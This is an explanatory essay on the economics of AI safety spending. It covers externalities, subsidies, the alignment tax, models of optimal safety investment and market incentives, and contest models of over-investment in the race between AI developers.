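# Paying for AI safety: market-based funding and the economics of wasteful AI development

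## What do economists mean by wasteful or efficient spending on AI?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, spend heavily to stay ahead of one another. They also spend on safety effort, meaning the money, staff and computing power used to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Each developer decides how much to spend on each based on its own profits, but many of the consequences fall on other people. Economists have studied this kind of mismatch for about a century, mostly in factories, farms and railways. They usually propose taxes on the harmful activity, subsidies for the helpful one, or private deals between the parties.

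Economists call spending efficient when no other use of the same resources would give people a larger total of benefits minus costs. They call the outcome with the largest total, counting everyone affected, the social optimum. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the Cambridge economist Pigou explained why self-interest does not always lead to it. Investors move money to wherever the private return is highest. That produces the best result for society only if the private return on each investment equals the return to society as a whole, and the two often differ.

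### Externalities and public goods

Economists now call the gap between the two returns an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Pigou described the idea without using the word. One person, while providing a paid service to a second, incidentally helps or harms third parties, and nobody can make those who benefit pay or make the person responsible compensate those who are harmed. He listed factory smoke and a landowner's rabbits overrunning the farm next door among the harms, and lighthouses and street-facing lamps among the benefits. He thought scientific research was the most important case, because its rewards pass so quickly from the inventor to the public.

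AI has both negative and positive externalities. If a developer sells a model to a business and a criminal uses the same model to break into a hospital's computers, the sale has contributed to harming a hospital that had no part in it. Competitors benefit without paying when a developer publishes a good method for detecting dangerous behaviour in models. A developer therefore gets only part of the benefit of its safety work, because much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on outsiders and much of the knowledge it produces also helps competitors.

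A related idea is the public good, which has two defining features. One person's use of it leaves no less for others (it is non-rival), and nobody can keep others from enjoying it (it is non-excludable). Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, set out the four combinations with international examples:

| | Use by one leaves less for others | Use by one leaves no less for others |
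|---|---|---|
| **Owners can exclude people** | Private good: a cross-border oil reserve | Club good: a satellite network |
| **Owners cannot exclude people** | Common good: ocean fish stocks | Public good: a stable climate |

A low risk of an AI catastrophe is a public good. Everyone benefits from it, including developers who did nothing to reduce the risk, so each developer has a reason to wait for the others to pay. Economists call this free riding. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may under-provide AI safety for this reason, since the benefits spread across the world while one company pays the costs. They note an exception from the older literature, in which an actor has so much at stake that it will supply the good whether or not anyone else contributes. They had powerful states in mind, though a very large developer might also qualify.

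The label fits some kinds of safety work better than others. A content filter on a company's chatbot also protects the company's reputation, which is a private benefit, and customers may pay for the filter. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that some safety work advances capabilities, and that some requires advanced capabilities. Such work can be profitable, which weakens the case for a subsidy, and sharing it freely can spread unwanted capabilities.

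### A $10 million safety project

In a hypothetical example, a developer could spend $10 million on a safety project that would cut the chance of an accident causing $50 billion of damage from 0.3% to 0.2%. That reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $50 million to society as a whole (0.1% of $50 billion), five times what the project costs.

The developer, however, would bear only 10% of the damage, through lawsuits, lost sales and a lower share price. (Limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they put in, helps keep that percentage low.) The project is therefore worth $5 million to the developer, which declines because it would cost $10 million. The project would break even for the developer only if it bore 20% of the damage.

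A subsidy of $5 million is the least that changes its mind. At exactly $5 million the developer is indifferent, so a careful funder would add a dollar. If the government pays the subsidy out of taxes, the accounts in millions of dollars look like this:

| | Project cost | Subsidy | Expected damage avoided | Cost of raising the tax | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | −10 | +5 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
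| Taxpayers | 0 | −5 | 0 | −1.5 | −6.5 |
| Everyone else at risk | 0 | 0 | +45 | 0 | +45 |
| Total | −10 | 0 | +50 | −1.5 | +38.5 |

The subsidy column adds up to zero, so the subsidy is a transfer, meaning that money changes hands without using up labour, chips or energy. The $10 million is a resource cost, because the engineers and computing power could have done other work. People who call a payment to a developer "waste" often confuse the two. The payment may be unfair or badly aimed, but someone else still has the money.

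Transfers still have a cost, though, because taxes discourage some work and investment, and society loses that output on top of the revenue. The $1.5 million assumes a loss of 30 cents per dollar of revenue, which is a rule of thumb. Finkelstein and Hendren (2020), in *Welfare Analysis Meets Causal Inference*, report that economists customarily use 0.3, "or maybe 0.5 if you're feeling pessimistic", and they call the resulting multiplier a "smudge factor". Bastani (2023), in *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds*, writes that scholars disagree about how to define this cost and how large it is. The choice hardly changes the result in the example, where society gains $40 million with no tax cost, $38.5 million at 30 cents and $37.5 million at 50 cents.

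The main worry is the estimate that the project lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. These accidents have never happened, so a funder has to rely on judgement to estimate both the original risk and how much the project lowers it. If the true reduction is smaller, the project is worth less to society and to the developer, which then needs a bigger subsidy to go ahead. At 30 cents of tax cost per dollar, the subsidy does net harm if the reduction is below about 0.025 percentage points, so the estimate can be almost four times too high before that happens. That margin would be comfortable for an engineering budget, but it may be too small for a guess about catastrophic risk.

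If the funder pays the whole $10 million, the developer does the same project and keeps the extra $5 million. Society's gain drops only to $37 million, because the extra payment is another transfer, with another $1.5 million of tax cost. By this measure, overpaying looks nearly harmless. It matters more to a funder with a fixed budget, who could have spent the extra $5 million on a second project elsewhere.

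Efficiency also doesn't depend on who pays. Lienke (2023), in *Justifying Redistributive Regulations*, points out that conventional cost-benefit analysis tests whether total benefits exceed total costs, not whether they are distributed fairly. In the example, taxpayers give a company $5 million so that it will endanger them less. Many people would object to that even after reading the bottom line of the table, and the arithmetic doesn't show that they are wrong.

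### The safety tax

AI researchers call the extra cost of making a system safe, compared with building an unsafe alternative, the safety tax or alignment tax. The $10 million is an example. *Alignment Tax*, by markovial, also counts extra developer time, extra computing power and lost performance. If the tax is zero, a developer has no reason to release the unsafe version. If making the system safe removes all of its usefulness, the only choice is between an unsafe system and none. markovial expects real cases to fall somewhere between these extremes.

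The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between paying the tax and reducing it. Companies or governments pay it by accepting the extra cost and holding a system back until it is safe. Researchers reduce it by making safe versions cheaper to build, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing ones easier to align. In the example, a $5 million subsidy helps the developer pay. If research cut the cost of the project from $10 million to $4 million, the developer would need no subsidy, because the project would cost less than the $5 million it saves the company. The research might also help every other developer with the same problem, which would make it a public good and leave it unclear who will fund it.

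Delay is often a larger part of the tax than direct spending. A project that delays a release by three months could cost a developer far more in lost customers than in salaries, and the loss depends on how close its rivals are.

### Price the harm, or let the parties bargain

To deal with externalities, Pigou proposed that the state use "bounties and taxes" to close the gap between private and social returns. Economists now use the term Pigouvian charge for a tax equal to the harm a decision does to others. In the example, a charge equal to the expected damage to outsiders would mean that the project cut the developer's bill by $45 million. Including the $5 million it saves on its own account, the developer would gain $50 million for an outlay of $10 million, so it would go ahead without being told to. For this to work, someone has to be able to estimate the harm and trace it to the developer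 responsible, the developer has to be able to pay, and the government has to set the rate at the right level and keep it there. *Pigou As Public Choice Economist, Not a Pigouvian*, a post on the blog Knowledge Problem, describes Pigou's own fear that politicians would get the calculations wrong and write loopholes for favoured groups. He also thought that for some activities, such as deceiving customers, even the first unit usually does net harm to society. He wanted to prohibit these, because a tax that still raises revenue leaves some of the activity going.

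Ronald Coase observed in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that stopping one party from harming another harms the first, so the question is which harm is worse. He imagined a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops, with the third steer destroying $3 worth. If the law makes the rancher liable, the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer up to $3 for its removal, and the rancher gives up that money by keeping the steer. Either way he keeps it only if it is worth more than $3 to him after his other costs, so the herd is the same size and the law only decides who pays whom. Economists call the careful version of this claim the Coase theorem. It requires rational parties and costless bargaining, as *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) sets out. The parties must also know at the start who holds which rights. Coase thought costless bargaining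 very unrealistic, because people have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. He conceded that when smoke affects a vast number of people, direct regulation may be the alternative. The bargaining result takes up only 14 of his article's 44 pages, by Medema's count, and his larger aim was to make economists compare imperfect arrangements, including doing nothing.

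AI accidents look much more like the smoke than the cattle. The outsiders in the example would gain $45 million from a project that needs only $5 million from them, but a bargain is unlikely if that gain is spread over 300 million people, because each has only 15 cents at stake. That is too little to hire a lawyer over, and anyone who did could expect the rest to free ride. A government or a large charity can act in their place, which is roughly what a subsidy is.

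Bargaining has a second weakness when the payments go to companies. Medema recounts an early objection to Coase that if one industry pays another to hold back, the paid industry becomes more profitable and new firms enter it to collect the payments. Coase's defenders replied that this happens only where entry is open. AI development is open to anyone with enough capital, whereas land ownership determines who a farmer's neighbours are.

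### What suits the industry and what suits everyone

Developers are few and know one another, so they can strike deals among themselves more easily than with the public. In such deals they aim for the industry optimum, the outcome that is best for all developers together. This outcome doesn't take account of customers and the public, and it can differ greatly from the social optimum.

Suppose that in the example a serious accident would hurt every developer, because regulators and customers would turn against the whole field, and that developers would together bear 30% of the damage. The project would then be worth $15 million to the industry. No developer would pay the $10 million cost alone, but as a group they would gain by splitting it. If the project cost $20 million, the group would reject it, even though society would still gain $30 million overall. Cooperation therefore leads developers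 to account only for the harm they do to each other, not the harm they do to everyone else.

The two standards can conflict when prices fall. When one developer releases a cheaper model, its rivals lose revenue, which looks like damage from inside the industry. Pigou dealt with the same complaint from the owners of canals and gasworks, who wanted protection from railways and electric light. He showed that customers gain what the old producers lose through lower prices, so the loss is no reason to hold back the new method. A price war between AI developers mostly transfers money to their customers. An agreement to end it could raise the industry's profits and leave society worse off.

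### Too little safety and too much spent on winning

Spending on AI can be inefficient in two ways. Developers may spend too little on safety because outsiders bear most of the harm, as in the $10 million project, and they may spend too much capital trying to beat one another.

Pigou described the second problem early on, in his discussion of advertising. If two rivals make equal efforts to win each other's customers, the result is the same as if neither had tried, and the money is wasted. He quoted a complaint in a 1908 railway memorandum that senior officials spent much of their time "scheming how to secure traffic for their own line" when they could have been working out how to run it more cheaply. Economists now study such rivalries as contests, in which each competitor's chance of winning a prize rises with its own spending and nobody gets the money back. If two developers each buy an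 extra $1 billion of chips and end up with the same customers and no better products, they have wasted $2 billion.

The condition about better products is the hardest to apply. Pigou accepted that some advertising informs people, and he would have taxed or banned purely competitive advertising only if the state could distinguish it from the rest. A single training run can both take customers from a rival and give them a more useful model, and a company's accounts will not show how much of the spending went to each.

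Either failure can occur without the other. A single developer with no rivals would waste nothing on trying to win, but it would still refuse the $20 million version of the project, because even if it bore 30% of the damage, it would gain only $15 million from that version. Two developers whose models could not harm outsiders, or who paid in full for any harm, might still build twice the data centres their customers needed. Fixing one failure also may not fix the other. A $5 million safety subsidy does nothing about duplicate data centres, and although a merger might eliminate the duplicates, most of the damage from an accident would still fall on people outside the company.

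## How much safety do developers and their customers pay for without outside help?

The $10 million project in the earlier example shows why a developer may turn down safety work whose value to society is five times its cost. The size of this problem depends on how much safety work would be worth paying for in total and how much developers and their customers already pay for.

### What would be worth spending

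In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) estimates how much it is worth spending to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. US agencies value a prevented death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. The argument puts no value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, agree that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future.

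In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk that arrives after about ten years. They should spend on safety until another dollar would do them more good as consumption. This gives the condition

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, η is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Cautious guesses of 0.01, 1% and 180 give about 1.8% of GDP a year.

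The full calculation needs an assumption about what money can achieve. In the baseline, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and no amount of money can remove half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Jones finds that the best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The answer moves a good deal when one input changes:

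| Input changed | Best annual spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| A future population as large as today's also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million combinations of inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. He told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

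These percentages look too high for the inputs behind them. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Jones values a one-point reduction at 1.2 years of GDP, so that spending would produce a benefit worth only about 0.3 years of GDP. The formula appears to give such high percentages because it counts the lost consumption once, although the spending continues for ten years. If all ten years are counted, the optimal spending in the baseline is zero. It rises to about 8% of GDP if the risk is 5%, and Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

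If a life is valued at $10 million, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is worth $1,000 to each person, or roughly $340 billion across the United States. Spending 1% of GDP on safety for a year would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about that much. That seems a small reduction to require, but nobody knows how to tell whether a safety programme has achieved it.

### What developers spend now

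Few public figures can be compared with the $310 billion. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers report how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

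That is a share of one budget in one week, and it leaves out salaries. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure gives a rough ceiling in dollars. It was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If all of it had gone to research, 6% would be about $540 million, or a little over $1 billion a year. The real figure for computing must be lower, because much of that money pays for running Claude for customers. Ten developers spending $1.1 billion each would reach about 3.5% of Jones's minimum. Governments and universities would presumably cover part of his total, but they would have to cover nearly all of it to close the gap.

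Nobody appears to have published a comparable share for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, or a dollar total for the industry, so outsiders have to use proxies. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) estimates that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses the safety share of developers' research, though its author admits that this may have little to do with how seriously a company takes the problem. A developer can publish many cheap papers or leave expensive work unpublished.

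Promises are not a reliable guide either. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would give 20% of its computing power to a new team working on severe risks. Haykel recounts in *AI Security Tax Incentives* that the company disbanded the team within a year. One of the team's leaders complained on resigning that the team had struggled to get computing power.

A safety budget also leaves out the sales a developer gives up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has listed decisions that he considers costly, including very strict filtering of biology requests, delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. The blogger thezvi, who often criticizes the company, accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these decisions had a substantial cost, none of which would be counted in the 6%.

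### Why client firms pay to prevent everyday errors

Some safety effort needs no outside money, because the companies that use AI lose money when it makes mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing client firms. The clients could be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies face fines and lose reputation when this happens, while the developer pays nothing directly.

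The developer moves first and decides how much safety training data to collect. Each client firm then bargains with it over an access fee, decides how much safety data of its own to add, and competes with the other firms for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the accident costs, k is the firm's own safety data and n is the developer's. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because general data helps a travel agency less than its own records do. The exponent β sets how fast accidents fall as data accumulates. Each extra batch of data prevents fewer accidents than the last, so a firm stops adding data when the next batch would cost more than it saves.

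Competition makes agencies do more to prevent accidents than they would if they were maximising their joint profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs on its existing sales, and it can also expand and take customers from other agencies. The gain from expanding is mostly a loss to its rivals, so the agencies would ignore it if they decided together, but each counts it in full when deciding alone.

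The table uses Tsoy's formulas to show how large the effect can be when the developer's own data isn't enough and the firms add to it. It assumes five firms and a β of 1, and sets the safety level that maximizes industry profit at 100 in each column.

| Safety level | Products fairly similar (γ = 0.5) | Products very similar (γ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Best for industry profit | 100 | 100 |
| Chosen by competing firms | 153 | 191 |
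| Best for profits and customers' gains from buying | 158 | 176 |

Competition takes firms almost to the level that is best for them and their customers together when their products are fairly similar, and past it when they are very similar. The last row leaves out direct injuries to customers from accidents. Tsoy adds these in an appendix, and they raise the best level if safety data can prevent most of them. Otherwise the best level may fall, because safer models are cheaper to use, so firms sell more and have more of the accidents that training can't prevent.

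However, more competition can reduce safety. As more firms enter, each sells less and earns less from lowering its cost per unit, so it aims for a lower level of safety. That level is still higher than would be best for the industry.

### Why the developer may spend too little

The developer benefits from safety only through the fees it charges. If a safer model is worth $1 million more to a client and the two have equal bargaining power, the developer can raise its fee by only about $500,000. It pays for the safety data before bargaining begins, so it can't threaten to take the work back.

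In Tsoy's model, a developer that gets half of the gain collects only about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, if ρ is 0.5 and clients pay a flat subscription on top of running costs. A fee per unit of text reduces data collection further, because it raises the client's cost on every sale and drives some of the client's customers to rivals, so the client loses more than the developer receives. With five firms selling fairly similar products, the developer then collects about 18% of the best amount.

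The clients could fix this by jointly paying the developer to do more safety work, but each negotiates its own fee and would rather the others paid.

The shortfall may not make the final products less safe. As long as client firms add their own data, they fill the gap exactly and total safety stays the same. But money is wasted, because five agencies each pay for work the developer could have done once for all of them. Total safety suffers only when the developer already supplies enough data that the clients add none.

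### Audits, fines and subsidies in the same model

A regulator could audit the client firms' finished systems and require a minimum level of safety. If the minimum is above what firms already do, they invest more, and the developer doesn't cut back. A minimum for the developer's own model also never lowers total safety. A moderate one can even raise the industry's profits when clients are adding data themselves, because it replaces some of the duplicated work. If either minimum is too strict, clients may stop using AI or the developer may leave the market. Tsoy contrasts these results with an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, in which weak safety rules can reduce investment. That model has only one client firm, so it leaves out competition between clients.

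Fines for accidents raise b, the accident cost, which leads to more safety investment. They need no public money, but they lower profits and may slow the spread of a useful technology. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, at the taxpayer's expense. When clients are adding data, the subsidy has to go to them to raise total safety investment, because a subsidy to the developer mostly replaces what clients would have spent. When the developer does all the safety work, the subsidy should go to the developer.

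Moving existing liability from the clients to the developer changes very little, because the developer raises its fees to cover the expected payouts and everyone invests as before. New liability can increase safety if it covers accidents that training can prevent.

These results are all theoretical. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly, that client firms are alike and that AI doesn't let one of them drive out the rest. The model covers only frequent, fairly small errors that become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows. The finding that competing firms may invest "too much" in safety can't be applied to catastrophes, which Tsoy explicitly excludes.

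### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

The exclusion of harm to third parties matters because client firms in the model pay only to prevent their own losses. Suppose a safeguard adds $10,000 a year to a travel agency's bill. The agency will buy it if it prevents $30,000 of botched bookings. But if the safeguard instead prevents $30,000 of expected harm to people who have never dealt with the agency, the agency gains nothing and has higher costs than a rival without it.

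Some safeguards make the product worse for customers. A strict filter on biology questions protects the public from a rare malicious user, but it also blocks some legitimate scientists, who then have a reason to prefer a developer with a weaker filter.

A large enough catastrophe would harm customers too, but this barely changes what they will pay for safety. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in a year. If one of them moved to a safer and more expensive developer, it would pay the whole difference in price and hardly change the risk it faces. This is the free-rider problem again, and better information doesn't solve it, because a customer who knows exactly how dangerous a model is may still buy it.

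### Does a reputation for safety sell?

Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's argument that Anthropic's commercial success comes from its work on safety, because businesses want models that they can easily control and understand. The company's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion a year later. That growth fits his argument, but it could also have come from customers liking how well Claude writes code.

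The following quarter suggests that usefulness matters a lot to customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's growth slowed and that it lost ground to OpenAI, mainly because customers found several of its models disappointing. Anthropic's reputation for safety was strong at the time, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published that July, gave it the highest overall grade of any developer. This is only one quarter, so it is weak evidence that customers weren't choosing mainly on safety.

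Control and predictability also benefit the buyer. A bank that pays for a model that follows instructions is protecting itself, just like the travel agency. Its purchase is weak evidence about whether it would pay to keep the same model from helping a stranger build a weapon.

Reputation can still give a developer a reason to consider outsiders' safety, because a scandal can drive away staff and customers and damage political goodwill. This works only if people can see what the developer is doing and then act on it. Public grades help people see, but xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral were all still in business after the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave them failing grades. Grades also reward what reviewers can observe, so publishing a good safety policy may be a cheaper way to earn a better grade than making the company safer.

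The stock market can push developers toward more safety or less. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a value of more than $1 trillion. If an accident knocked 1% off that, shareholders would lose more than $10 billion, which is a strong reason to prevent embarrassing failures. But delaying a model can also hurt the share price, and legal experts quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) worry that this will affect decisions about risky releases. A trust meant to protect Anthropic's mission appoints four of its seven directors, but the company's seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Shareholders also have limited liability, so once an accident is bad enough to destroy the company, they lose nothing more if it is ten times worse.

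### Safety that pays for itself

Developers would need little encouragement if safety work also made their models better. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post from 2024, argues that this already happens, which would make the safety tax negative. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answers people prefer. The method made models less toxic and much more useful, so even developers with little interest in safety adopted it. Anthropic reported in 2022 that such training improved its large models but made small ones less capable. The post also cites OpenAI's o1 models of 2024, which it says became both better at solving problems and harder to trick into breaking their rules.

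Readers of the post reasonably objected that the raters in these projects rewarded helpful answers as well as harmless ones. If a developer told them to reward only helpfulness, the model would probably be at least as capable, so rewarding harmlessness still has a cost. Another commenter pointed out that safety work can improve a model and still be expensive, if spending the same money elsewhere would have improved it more.

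The argument applies to profitable safety work, which needs outside funding least. Delaying a finished model for three months of tests or refusing a dangerous request wins few customers.

### Concentrating the cost on a few tasks

Safety could also become affordable if developers used the most expensive safeguards only on tasks where a mistake could be catastrophic. For those tasks, they might use a slower, more thoroughly tested model or have several other systems check each step. Suppose these safeguards make a task cost 100 times as much as normal. Using them on every task would ruin any developer, but using them on 0.1% of tasks would raise the total bill by only about 10%, assuming that all tasks normally cost the same.

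The result depends heavily on that 0.1%. If 1% of tasks need the treatment, the total bill roughly doubles. Someone also has to identify the dangerous tasks in advance, and a malicious user will try to make a dangerous request look ordinary. This is easier where the developer controls the work itself, because it can restrict sensitive jobs to a few trusted systems, much as a company lets only a few employees make bank transfers.

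One obvious candidate for costly safeguards is the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. According to EconoTimes, AI-driven research and development took about 12% of Anthropic's research computing in that week of July. If safeguards made all of that work cost 100 times as much, the research computing bill would rise about thirteenfold. The developer would have to limit the safeguards to a much smaller set of critical steps, such as changes to the systems that monitor its models.

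Customers might pay for some safety themselves. A company moving its main database could well choose a much more expensive and reliable AI system, since it would suffer if the data disappeared. When a task mainly endangers strangers, no customer has an obvious reason to cover even a 10% increase in cost, and a developer that covers it voluntarily has to accept lower profits or charge more than its rivals.

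## Does competition between AI developers waste capital?

Developers spend a small share of their money on safety. They spend much more on the chips and data centres they need to keep up with one another. How much of that money they waste depends on how hard they compete and on what the extra chips are good for.

### The standard contest

Economists usually start from a model by Gordon Tullock in which each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal sequential contests*, derives the solution for any number of equal competitors. If a developer spends x on a prize worth V, and its rivals spend Y between them, its expected profit is

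V × x / (x + Y) − x

The developer adds money until another dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar, which happens when

V × Y / (x + Y)² = 1

If there are n equal developers, they all spend the same amount, so Y is (n − 1)x. Putting that into the condition gives

spending by each developer = (n − 1)V / n²

spending by all of them = (n − 1)V / n

If three developers compete for a $90 billion prize, each spends $20 billion, for a total of $60 billion. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, worth $30 billion on average, and so expects a net gain of $10 billion.

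If they had spent $1 billion each, their chances would have been the same and each would have expected to gain $29 billion. But if one developer raised its spending to about $11 billion while its two rivals stayed at $1 billion each, it would win 85% of the time and expect to gain about $65 billion. None of them can trust the others to hold back, which is one attraction of a limit that binds everyone, with or without tradable allowances for computing power.

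Economists call this using up of the prize rent dissipation. It gets worse as more developers join, although each one spends less (figures in billions of dollars):

| Developers | Each spends | Together they spend | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.5 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 72 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 81 | 0.9 |

The same numbers apply if the developers divide a $90 billion market in proportion to their spending. This is closer to the current AI market, since several developers have many customers.

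The formula predicts how much developers will spend, but estimating how much of that is wasted requires an assumption about what the money buys. If the prize is worth $90 billion however little they spend, nearly all of the $60 billion is wasted. If a developer has to spend at least $15 billion to build the technology, at most $45 billion is wasted, and less if the extra chips make the product better.

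### When the biggest spender always wins

In Tullock's model, a developer that spends a little less than its rival has a slightly lower chance of winning. An all-pay auction is harsher, because the highest spender always wins and the others still lose what they spent. A rival could beat any fixed budget by spending slightly more, so each developer has to keep its spending unpredictable.

With two developers and a $90 billion prize, each ends up choosing any amount between zero and $90 billion with equal likelihood. A developer that spends $30 billion then wins a third of the time, so its winnings average $30 billion and it breaks even. The same is true of any other amount in the range. Each developer spends $45 billion on average, so their combined spending averages $90 billion, the full value of the prize. In a single race, the total could be anything from almost nothing to almost $180 billion.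 Three equal developers would also spend a combined $90 billion on average.

Competitors waste less when they are unequal. If the prize is worth $90 billion to one developer and only $60 billion to the other, average total spending in the auction falls to $50 billion, because the weaker developer often stays out. Naudé and Dimitri (2018) used an all-pay model in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* to study a race to build AI with general, human-level abilities. They concluded that only the most competitive teams would take part, so the field would probably stay small.

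Hinnosaar shows that total spending also rises when developers move one after another and can see what the earlier ones have spent. In the $90 billion example, the first of three developers spends about $32 billion, the second $24 billion and the third $15 billion, for a total of $71 billion. The early movers spend more to discourage those behind them, but the later ones don't cut back enough to offset it. Even the first developer expects to gain less than $9 billion, compared with $10 billion when all three choose at once.

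This suggests that secrecy would save money if the spending is wasteful, but publicity would be better if it is useful research. In practice, the largest technology companies announce and revise their investment plans every quarter. The developers in Hinnosaar's model choose only once, so it is a rough guide to how these companies react to one another.

### Duplicated research and business stealing

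Economists who study patent races account for the possibility that a second competitor makes success more likely, which a contest with a fixed prize leaves out. Suppose a discovery is worth $30 billion to society, and whoever makes it first collects all of that. One team can spend $10 billion for a 60% chance of success, which produces $18 billion of value on average, a net gain of $8 billion.

A second team with the same odds, working independently, raises the chance that somebody succeeds to 84%. That adds $7.2 billion of expected value but costs another $10 billion, so society would be better off without the second team. But if a coin toss settles ties, the second team has a 42% chance of getting the prize. That chance is worth $12.6 billion, more than the team's costs, so the team joins the race. The first team's expected winnings fall by $5.4 billion, which accounts for part of the second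 team's $12.6 billion. Economists call this transfer business stealing and the overlapping work duplication.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled firms that invest without knowing when a discovery will come. When more firms compete, each invests less, but the discovery arrives sooner on average. Each firm still invests more than would be best for society, because it ignores that its investment lowers its rivals' chances of making the discovery first. Too many firms also enter if entry is unrestricted. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity*, found that an industry can spend too much on research even though each firm makes less progress than it should, because the firms all pay for similar work.

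These results depend on how much the winner collects. Loury assumes the prize equals the discovery's full value to society. If the winner collects only part of that value because others also benefit, a race that looks wasteful may be worth having.

Stanford Economic Review's *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026) argues that AI developers may invest mainly to stay ahead because they ignore the profits they destroy at other companies, an effect known as business stealing. The commentary adds that cheap competitors such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek could reduce spending by shortening the time a leader can charge high prices, or increase it by making everyone race harder. The contest formula allows for both effects, since halving the prize halves total spending, while going from two developers to three raises it by a third.

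### An estimate from the Bank for International Settlements

In July 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, published an estimate of over-investment in *The AI investment race*, by its economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul. The paper models firms that compete for a few dominant positions. Investment by the whole industry improves the technology, but most of the rewards go to a handful of winners. Each firm therefore invests partly to take revenue from the others, which does little for society.

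Rungcharoenkitkul fitted the model to company accounts and published deals. In a cautious baseline, the industry invests about 1.5 times the efficient amount, so about a third of the investment is excessive. If demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices bring in fewer extra sales, the industry invests about three times the efficient amount, and about two-thirds is excessive. This is plausible because extra capacity then attracts few new buyers and mostly drives down prices. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on how customers respond to cheaper AI.

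Debt makes this kind of race more dangerous. Firms borrow to build early and gain a head start. If revenue then disappoints, they may have to sell specialised chips when few others want them. In the model, losses grow with the amount of debt.

Circular financing adds to the risk. In September 2025, for example, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy millions of Nvidia's chips (Takshashila, *The AI Investment Cycle*, 2026). OpenAI's finance chief said that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia". The payments are transfers, but they let firms commit to more chips than they could otherwise afford, and one firm's failure can then spread to others.

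*Progress and peril* (2026), from the BIS's annual report, uses the same model to calculate the AI industry's total surplus, which is revenue minus investment and debt payments. In the model, the surplus shrinks as competition drives investment higher, and it could become negative if AI proves only half as productive as hoped. This measure leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, so a negative surplus would mean that the industry had lost money, though society as a whole might still have gained.

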